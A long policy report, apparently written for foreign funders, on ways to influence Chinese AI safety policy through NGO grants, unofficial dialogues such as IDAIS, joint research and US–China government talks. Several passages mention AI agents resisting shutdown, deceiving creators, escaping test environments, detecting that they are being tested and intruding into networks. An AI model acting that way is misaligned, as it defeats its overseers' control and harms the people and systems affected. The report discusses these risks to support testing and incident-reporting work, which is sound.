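In 2006 Beijing Yirenping, an anti-discrimination group that received foreign grants, began using lawsuits, open letters and press coverage to defend people with hepatitis B, a chronic infection that roughly 100 million people in China carried. The campaign succeeded in 2010, when three ministries banned hepatitis B tests in most hiring and school admissions. In March 2015 police raided the group's office, soon after detaining five feminist activists, some of whom had worked with the group. A foreign ministry spokesman said the group would be punished.

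| | Energy Foundation China | Guangdong labour groups | Beijing Yirenping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with state goals | Strong: energy security and new industries | Partial: lawful pay, but independent bargaining | Good on public health; weaker on women's rights activism |
| Form of pressure | Research, pilot projects and advice | Collective bargaining, sometimes during strikes | Lawsuits, open letters and publicity |
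| Local partner | State institutes, with the NDRC as supervisory unit | Workers and small independent centres | Lawyers, patients and journalists |
| Timing | Officials were writing the first standards | Strikes were rising as the economy slowed | Success by 2010; raid in 2015 as controls tightened |
| Result | Adopted policies and continued work | Some settlements, then arrests | A national ban on tests, then a raid |

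These cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. All three had foreign money, so foreign funding alone did not decide the outcome. That funding became dangerous when officials could connect it to organised pressure. The energy and labour cases suggest that the form of pressure and the local partner matter more than whether the goal sounds acceptable. Yirenping's history also shows that a method officials tolerate in one period can lead to police action five years later.

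### How AI safety compares

AI safety has several of the advantages that helped Energy Foundation China. Officials already say that AI should remain under human control, and much of the work is technical. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT can act as local partners with access to standards committees. The timing is also good because the agent standard's drafters still have to decide what to test.

An energy regulator can measure fuel consumption or sulphur dioxide, but there is no agreed measure of how controllable an AI agent is. Energy policy also created companies that profited from it, such as wind turbine and solar panel makers, which therefore had good reason to defend it. Safety testing mostly adds costs for AI developers. Cybersecurity companies that sell such testing could become allies, though they would probably prefer rules that require their own products.

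The greatest disadvantage is suspicion of foreigners. In the 2000s, foreign energy specialists mostly brought knowledge into China, which officials welcomed. In AI, officials also fear that knowledge will leave. Officials who want to keep AI under control can therefore have reason both to improve the testing of a model and to ban sharing that model with a foreign partner. Travel restrictions make it even harder to build the long personal relationships that Energy Foundation China relied on.

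Proposals that help China deploy AI more safely have the best chance of success under these conditions. A call to slow development would conflict with a central state goal, and none of the successes in these cases suggests that foreign campaigners could overcome that conflict. A foundation could follow the energy model by paying a Chinese institute to measure how often AI agents resist shutdown and letting the institute take the results to TC260's working group. If the foundation instead paid engineers to organise their colleagues across several companies around the same results, officials would be more likely to view the effort as labour organising than as research.

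## Unofficial dialogues, joint research and training

Unofficial dialogues give foreign funders a chance to hear how Chinese advisers reason and to argue with them in private. A grant to a Chinese institute can produce evidence for a standards committee, but it gives the funder little chance for such exchanges. Joint papers, translations and training work more slowly, by changing what specialists know before an official asks for their advice.

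### How a meeting works

Most dialogue series have one convener in each country, which recruits that country's delegation. A typical delegation mixes technical specialists with former officials who still know people in government. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side and John Allen, a retired general who was then Brookings's president, led the American side. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, said at a Brookings (2025) event that he had since led the American delegation.

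Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues often need permission to travel, while an American professor can usually accept an invitation without asking the government. The Chinese delegation therefore consists of people whom some authority was willing to send. They are less representative of Chinese opinion than a random group of experts would be, but officials at home are more likely to read what they report.

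Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eighth US-China Conference* (2016), on nuclear weapons, brought together people from the US State and Energy departments, the National Security Council, and China's foreign and defence ministries.

Many organisers use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Others keep the conversation confidential and publish only the results. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which followed talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, lists the delegates and their joint recommendations, but the discussion was off the record. Some subjects are too sensitive even for confidential talks. IAPS, an American AI policy institute, points out in *Topics for Track IIs* that governments may want to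 keep their offensive AI capabilities secret.

Afterwards, American participants can brief former colleagues, and Chinese participants can write internal memos. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group active in nuclear talks, gives a rare account of how Chinese participants' views reach officials. At a meeting in Shanghai, one Chinese expert said the chance to avoid an arms race had passed and blamed the United States. Senior Chinese officials received a summary of the Chinese participants' views. The group thinks it highly likely that these views contributed to Beijing's decision to suspend official nuclear talks.

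### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together scientists rather than former diplomats. Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in 2023. The Safe AI Forum organises the series and says it takes no money from AI companies. The table draws on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

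| Meeting | Some of those who signed or took part | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Signed: the four founders, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from frontier AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed: the founders, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
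| Venice, September 2024 | Signed: the founders, Hinton, Tang Jie of Zhipu, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, former Irish president Mary Robinson | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and money for safety and verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Took part: Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Mandatory testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
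| London, April 2026 | Signed: the four founders | Testing before release, delayed release of dangerous models, checks on users' identities, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The signatories' proposals became more specific over time. At the first meeting, Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety should not build or deploy their systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Venice text, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. In London, the signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous hacking ability in a legal agreement, instead of relying on voluntary promises alone.

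The scientists also changed the main subject between the Shanghai and London statements. The Shanghai statement dealt with AI systems that deceive people and undermine attempts to control them. The London statement mostly concerns criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, with loss of control mentioned as a later danger. It predicts that people with minimal capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Governments can discuss such people without accusing one another. ChinaFile notes that a month later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the purpose of US-China talks as keeping AI models away from non-state actors. But Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so fear of that model could have led the scientists and Bessent to the same subject separately.

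The attendees are the best evidence of access in China. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Zhou Bowen was already directing Shanghai AI Laboratory when he took part in the 2025 meeting, and by the following March he chaired TC260's AI safety working group. The scientists also met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The organisers report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but this did not commit anyone to anything.

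Zhang made the strongest claim about influence in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), where he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as references when making policy. He helped found the series, and he did not name a Chinese document that used the statements. The timing is compatible with his claim. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 warned of AI that copies itself and seeks control, and two months after the Shanghai meeting it added its principle on preventing loss of control. But the drafters could have learned of the same dangers from foreign research. Uptake is easier to document at the United Nations, whose telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the first two statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

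### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are more useful for studying what repeated meetings can do, because the two institutions have kept them going. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the earlier rounds, and the delegations met in neutral countries. Both sides say progress was uneven. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly". In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings's China centre, describes meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

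One advance was a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the delegations discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to negotiate shared ones. Compromise wording could have hidden the differences official negotiators most need to know about.

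The delegations also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over that decision in November 2024, several months after Brookings published the experts' agreement. This is the most promising case of an idea from the talks reaching the leaders, although the United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022. Washington therefore did not get the idea from the talks, but American officials may have learned from them that Beijing could accept it.

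However, the two governments were poorly prepared for the first official AI talks, in May 2024, despite nearly five years of unofficial discussion. Hass calls the talks "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

### The nuclear precedent

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 cited Cold War cooperation to prevent nuclear catastrophe. The history between American and Chinese nuclear scientists is a better guide to what AI talks might achieve.

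In May 1988 Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist, went to Beijing as an adviser on a particle collider. He also chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that had held private arms control talks with Soviet scientists, and he wanted to start similar talks in China. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) quotes Panofsky's diary, where he called the names of his Chinese counterparts "a somewhat frightening list" because several worked directly on atomic weapons. The meeting went well, and the discussions continued.

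Panofsky could draw on contacts that others had built over decades. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes that American scholars formally launched a committee for exchanges with mainland China in 1966, six years before Richard Nixon's visit. Several of the Chinese scientists on Panofsky's list had studied in the United States in the 1940s.

Over the following decade, some Chinese weapons scientists became specialists in arms control. Li Bin, a physicist from a weapons research institute, held a fellowship at American universities in the mid-1990s, joined China's delegation to the test ban talks in 1996, and later taught arms control at Tsinghua. In 1997 the foreign ministry created its arms control department, whose head now coordinates China's AI diplomacy.

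Scholars disagree about how much this community changed policy. Alastair Iain Johnston set out the main question in a 1996 article, "Learning versus adaptation". A government learns, in his sense, when its leaders change their basic beliefs, for example by concluding that limits on their own weapons can make them safer. It adapts when it keeps its beliefs but changes its behaviour because the costs and benefits have changed. Johnston found that adaptation explained most of China's new arms control policy up to then. A government that has only adapted may reverse its policy when pressure on it eases.

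Wang writes only that the dialogue Panofsky started "may" have helped convince China's leaders to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* explains China's decision to sign the test ban mainly through international pressure, China's concern for its image and a fierce internal debate. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen grant aid in protest, and Central Asian governments had complained about tests near their borders. China signed despite deep reservations among its military scientists.

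The second explanation fits the timing of the decision better. It also shows that contact with foreigners does not make a scientific community support restraint, since the people who knew most about the weapons were among those with the most to lose. But leaders under pressure needed someone to explain what China would give up under a test ban and how inspectors would enforce it. The exchanges may have made it easier for China to join a treaty without making its leaders want one.

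Politics also affected technical talks. Panofsky led the American side in 1959 talks with Soviet scientists on detecting nuclear tests in space. He found that whenever the two sides disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought detection would be easier than the Americans did, which matched each government's political interests. Chinese and American experts could disagree in the same way about how reliably a test can show that an AI agent is under control.

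During exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear scientists, American laboratory staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities and learned enough about its test tunnels to estimate the power of its weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). In return, they shared methods for tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms agreements. American suspicions of Chinese espionage ended the laboratory exchanges in the late 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* describes unofficial conferences that continued afterwards, including one in Hangzhou that a Chinese weapons institute helped to organise.

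AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build most of the leading models, so an agreement among government scientists would leave out many of the people who matter. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control for AI at this stage. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he says the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He would discuss standards and guidelines instead. His objection applies more to treaties than to training experts. In the nuclear case, that training took place years before China was ready to sign any agreement.

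### Papers, translation and training

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, gives experts in both countries a common set of facts. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that it was meant to build "a shared evidence base" for decisions. In 2026, before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS cited its findings on cyberattacks and biological risks in an article arguing that the two governments should discuss AI safety. The report is foreign-led, but more than 100 experts wrote it, so an adviser such as Xiao can cite it without appearing to repeat an American argument.

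Joint papers can also involve people with access to leaders. In 2023, Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University and researchers at Cambridge and other foreign universities published a long survey of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions. One co-author, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The survey gave Chinese students a single text covering both foreign and Chinese research.

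Researchers can agree on research questions more easily than governments can agree on rules. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Hu Naying of CAICT as a participant, alongside researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Her participation matters more than that of another scientist who had already signed a warning, because CAICT had ranked loss of control as a fairly low priority only months before.

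Translation needs more care than it often gets. The English text of the London statement ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" in the English text and already hard to avoid in the Chinese. These differences do not change what the signatories asked for, but a Chinese official who compared the two versions could reasonably wonder how carefully the scientists had checked their numbers.

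Courses and fellowships take the longest to show results. A fellowship may have helped Li Bin's career, but he already worked on arms control when he received it and might have reached the same position anyway. The Chinese delegation to the Shanghai nuclear talks brought young scientists and analysts, giving them a chance to learn how such meetings work. The Safe AI Forum has begun to build similar links in AI. In March 2026 it held a safety seminar with Tsinghua's College of AI, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

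Politics can also interrupt this work. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that Chinese scientific societies shunned NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2026 after its organisers excluded some Chinese scholars because of American sanctions.

### Broad outreach or a few experts

Outside organisations disagree about whether to spread ideas about AI risk widely in China or to work quietly with a few well-placed people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a related argument in 2018 against rushing to translate the ideas of effective altruism into other languages. He warned that a movement's first translations and spokespeople fix its reputation, and that later corrections reach fewer people. He preferred to start with a small number of experts who knew both cultures and could adapt the ideas. In China, warnings about AI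 risk can also become tied to American export controls, as Dario Amodei's did.

In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Brookings fellow Chan gives a further reason to adapt the message. He argues that safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. Chinese companies have less computing power and think that AI able to improve itself rapidly is still far off, so they see little reason to slow down for it. He finds more common ground on cyberattacks and systems that run out of control. A talk on how an AI agent broke out of its test environment may therefore hold an audience that would stop listening if the speaker opened with human extinction.

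Relying on a few experts also has drawbacks. The four founders of IDAIS have led the series since 2023, and many other people have signed more than one of its statements. A travel ban, a retirement or a fall from favour could close a channel that took years to build. A small circle also controls what everyone else hears, and its members may leave out ideas that would embarrass their employers. Few of the engineers who decide how Chinese companies train and test models attend private meetings like the one in Venice.

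Outsiders mostly cannot control the first impression, though the cautious approach also assumes they can. Foreign writing on AI risk reached Chinese policy advisers years ago, and Chinese researchers can read new English papers as soon as they appear.

No study has compared the two approaches in China, so the choice depends on how easily an organisation could correct a mistake. A course on testing AI agents can reach thousands of engineers, and its teachers can fix an error in the next edition. A public demand that China slow its AI development would be much harder to take back. It therefore makes sense to share technical material widely and to test policy proposals first with a few Chinese experts who can say how officials would read them.

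### Do the participants only agree with one another?

Critics say unofficial talks let people without power repeat views they already share. IDAIS is open to this criticism because scientists who reject its concerns have little reason to attend, and a consensus statement leaves out whatever participants could not agree on.

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, accepts that unofficial experts will never have more access than diplomats, but argues that they have more time. Officials rarely have a hundred hours to explore a subject, and they can disown an unofficial idea that fails. This is a good defence of talks that produce new proposals, but not of a series that publishes the same warning every year.

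Part of the criticism does not apply to the nuclear talks in Shanghai, where Chinese experts said unwelcome things and senior officials learned of them. The Brookings glossary also recorded differences instead of minimizing them. Both are better signs of a useful meeting than a long list of famous signatories.

Kyle Chan told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China", which no private convener can provide. At the same event, Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on subjects such as how to build a test environment that an AI model cannot escape and how to test a model that can detect it is being tested. Chinese engineers can use the answers without a minister's approval, provided that export rules let them discuss the subject. Organisers who want their next meeting to have more effect could invite someone drafting China's standard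 for AI agents in place of one of the famous scientists.

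## Government talks and international bodies

In September 2026, Beijing and Washington promised to warn each other if an AI agent escapes human control. Private experts can work out how to test agents, but only governments can make this promise. The two governments made it through an official channel that had been used for one meeting in 2024 and then was inactive for two years.

### Geneva, Lima and the freeze

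The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, chaired them with Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang, a specialist in relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation, although the CAC, the NDRC, MOST and MIIT also sent officials.

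China objected at the meeting to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio. The two sides also discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI development. They issued no joint statement.

Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, making it the channel's firmest result so far. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing it, though the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already agreed on the same principle. The statement included no way to check compliance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed rules for assessing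 risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which uses are acceptable.

They held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026. Some Chinese experts publicly called for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, and in February Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

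### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

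Shortly before Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, Bessent signalled that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). His team met He Lifeng's in New York on 20 September and discussed a communication channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their meeting later that week, Trump and Xi approved a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

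The two governments describe these results in similar terms but use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both men agreed to the change. But the Chinese foreign ministry's own account uses "China-US AI Dialogue", and three days after the summit its spokesman Guo Jiakun was still calling it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The claim that Xi agreed to the new name therefore comes from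 the American side, and Chinese officials have not acted on it.

The American and Chinese accounts differed more after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this. The Chinese account covers safety risks and human control of AI in general, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it does not mention limits on military systems. Bessent did not say whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government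 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it rests on one side's recollection of a conversation and is much weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement.

| Subject | Both governments | Washington only |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | It covers AI's risks and benefits | The leaders agreed to say "SI" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to set one up | It will carry direct alerts about serious incidents |
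| Testing | No published agreement | The two sides expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision to use them (2024) | |
| Other military uses | No published agreement | Humans must take part in any military decision made with AI |

Bessent made the statements on testing and alerts in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises. He spoke of the alert channel as still to come, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also describes the two countries as "establishing" it, so it was probably not working by then.

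### The missing November round

The September agreement provided for another exchange in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer is what one would expect if He Lifeng and the commerce ministry, rather than the diplomats, run the channel.

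The only specific date for the China-US AI dialogue comes from United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that both governments had confirmed a round for the 27th. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at their summit on 19 November, which was separate from the dialogue, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xi also asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

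There seems to be no public record that the 27 November round took place or was cancelled. Bessent and He led the September talks and were the obvious people to lead this round, but nobody has confirmed that they did or published a result. Governments sometimes say nothing about working meetings, but the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first US-China farm trade talks, held on 23 and 24 November, the day after they ended (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Both governments would also have wanted to announce a success before the leaders' next expected meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A postponement, or a meeting with little to announce, therefore looks more likely than a breakthrough.

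The dispute over chips may have hindered the AI round, though no source links the two. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, offers a simpler explanation for the order of events in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He says farm trade is easier to advance than AI, and that both sides may prefer to start with something that brings results.

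### What a private expert can supply

Anyone who wants to influence a round of talks has to reach the negotiators weeks beforehand, because officials settle the agenda, participants and subjects before the day of the meeting. According to United Daily News, they discussed all three for the November round in several exchanges, some in person and some online.

Experts can brief a delegation, most easily their own country's. The Treasury leads for the United States, and its officials know more about tariffs and sanctions than about AI agents. The same is true of He Lifeng, so a foreign specialist might reach his team through CAICT or Tsinghua. A few prominent people meet senior officials directly. On 13 November, Wang Yi, the foreign minister, met the American participants in the Beijing political dialogue and told them the two countries should widen cooperation on AI, according to Minh Phương's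 *Trung Quốc* (2026). On 4 December, He Lifeng received Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and said he hoped the firm and other American businesses would keep offering "rational and objective" views, according to 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“*. That account does not mention AI. A small non-profit will not get such a meeting, but it may know someone who can.

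A draft protocol saves officials work if they can accept its premises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and on methods for testing models, but warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A draft that asks both countries for the same information, and that has a Chinese co-author, avoids this objection. Drafters can also publish the idea in Chinese. In late November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the US-China AI dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). An article like this needs only an editor's consent, and it can reach officials who would never see an English policy brief.

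A test method is probably the easiest of the three to offer, because neither side has to concede anything to try it. A laboratory could give both delegations the same test of whether an agent leaves its assigned environment. Each side would run it on its own models, keep the scores private, and discuss any problems with the test. Xiao Qian of CISS has made a similar proposal for technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises based on imagined incidents. The method should not include working attack tools, which could fall under either country's export controls.

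People close to the negotiations do seem to listen to private experts. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with participants in unofficial dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and third-party organisations that move between China and the United States. These conversations left its writer more optimistic than a few months earlier. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that both countries planned to take up specific issues in November, including a common scale of risk and rules for reporting incidents. Private experts had proposed both ideas months earlier, but officials could also have thought of them independently.

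### One proposal: incident notification

If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power utility's computers during a test, the Chinese authorities would see an intrusion from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an incident is not a deliberate attack.

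A phone line between the United States and China will not be enough on its own, because either side can refuse a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. Yuyuan Tantian lists what the governments would still have to settle for AI: which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent.

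A workable first version could be very short. Within a day of learning about an incident, the notifying government would identify the affected network, state that it had not ordered the intrusion, and name an engineer who can answer questions. It would not have to explain the cause, which may take weeks to find. A government that had launched an attack could send the same message, so the notice would be more believable if the company then shut the agent down at an agreed time and the other side could see the traffic stop.

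Even this would need the consent of many agencies. The division below is inferred from their existing powers, because neither government has published one.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | CAC, with CNCERT and CAICT advising | Commerce Department's AI testing centre; the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| How does the government find out? | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security | Companies, CISA and the FBI |
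| What may it tell a foreign government? | Ministry of State Security | Intelligence agencies and the Justice Department |
| Could it be a military matter? | Central Military Commission | Defense Department |
| Who sends and answers messages? | Commerce or foreign ministry, with He Lifeng's approval | Treasury or State Department, with White House approval |

On the Chinese side, the third row is the most likely to fail. The Ministry of State Security is wary of foreign intelligence gathering, and He Lifeng cannot overrule it through the trade mechanism because the ministry answers to other senior leaders. The proposal could reduce this risk by excluding from the first notice anything the ministry would want to protect, such as the vulnerability that the agent used.

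The second row is easier to fix. TC260's emergency guidelines already tell companies to report significant incidents, and the CAC could add escaped agents to the list. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026. That gives some substance to California state senator Jerry McNerney's suggestion to Yuyuan Tantian that the state could build trust and a framework for cooperation first, because Washington may move slowly.

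### The bodies Beijing prefers

China describes its talks with Washington as one part of a wider system in which the United Nations should have the central role, a position Guo repeated in September. This position suits China because each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries want what China offers them, such as training and cheap models. It still leaves room for agreement with the United States. In 2024 each country co-sponsored a non-binding AI resolution led by the other. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was on building AI capacity in poorer countries.

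The UN is also the most open of these bodies to foreign NGOs. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to governments, companies, scientists and civil society. Researchers can reach the panel by publishing work its members will want to cite. NGOs can apply for consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, which gives them entry passes and the right to submit written statements. China sits on the committee that reviews the applications, and any member can delay one for years by asking more questions. A group that tests models is less likely to be delayed this way than one that documents surveillance.

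Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home, and Wang Yi signed the founding agreement a year later. The United States has not joined, despite the Chinese ambassador's invitation in November 2026. Countries that sign such an agreement usually still have to ratify it, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of who will fund the organisation or follow its advice. China's proposal covered joint innovation, help for developing countries, and the alignment of rules and standards, but included no power to inspect laboratories or punish companies. Unless the organisation's rules provide for observers, a foreign NGO's best way to take part is probably through a member government or one of the Shanghai institutes. The organisation could be useful for teaching officials from smaller countries how to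 test models, but may be a poor place to seek limits on Chinese developers.

The Shanghai conference, WAIC, is much easier to enter. Companies exhibit there and foreign scientists speak. Xi's appearance in 2026 raised its standing, but it has no decision-making power. A foreign non-profit still needs an eligible Chinese partner and the usual police filing to organise its own session, while an individual speaker needs only an invitation and a visa.

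APEC has 21 member economies, works by consensus and adopts no binding rules. China hosted it in 2026. Business has a formal role, because each leader appoints up to three people to an advisory council and executives attend their own summit, which brought Chen to Shenzhen. NGOs and academics mostly need an invitation from a working group, whose members must agree to it. In 2024 and 2026, APEC was useful for AI safety mainly because it brought the American and Chinese presidents to the same city.

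Beijing also builds support for its position one country at a time. On 25 November Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart backed stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*. The Dutch government started a series of summits on military AI in 2023, and China declined to endorse the main document of the second one, in Seoul. The new statement doesn't commit China to anything it refused there, but Dutch experts and their government can cite it when they ask for Chinese officials to attend the next meeting.

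### Will Beijing bargain in good faith?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing will not bargain in good faith without pressure. He reasons that a country trying to catch up gains little by accepting limits, and can use talks to complain about export controls while its companies close the gap. In his view, a larger American lead in computing power would give Beijing a reason to want limits on both sides.

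Some of the record supports him. China raised export controls in Geneva, and the nuclear test ban is a precedent for Beijing accepting limits under international pressure. Xi still met Trump three days after the chip rules of 16 November and asked for cooperation on AI safety. But pressure can backfire. In July 2024 China suspended official nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and there was no sign that the suspension made Washington's position any easier.

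Matt Sheehan and others would start with technical exchanges on testing, which do not require either government to accept a limit on what it builds. Xiao Qian, in Beijing, similarly calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and wants to work on narrow issues where the risks are clearly shared. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue from US self-interest, expecting talks to show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. That benefit does not depend on Chinese good faith, though Chinese officials presumably know that they could learn the same things about the United States.

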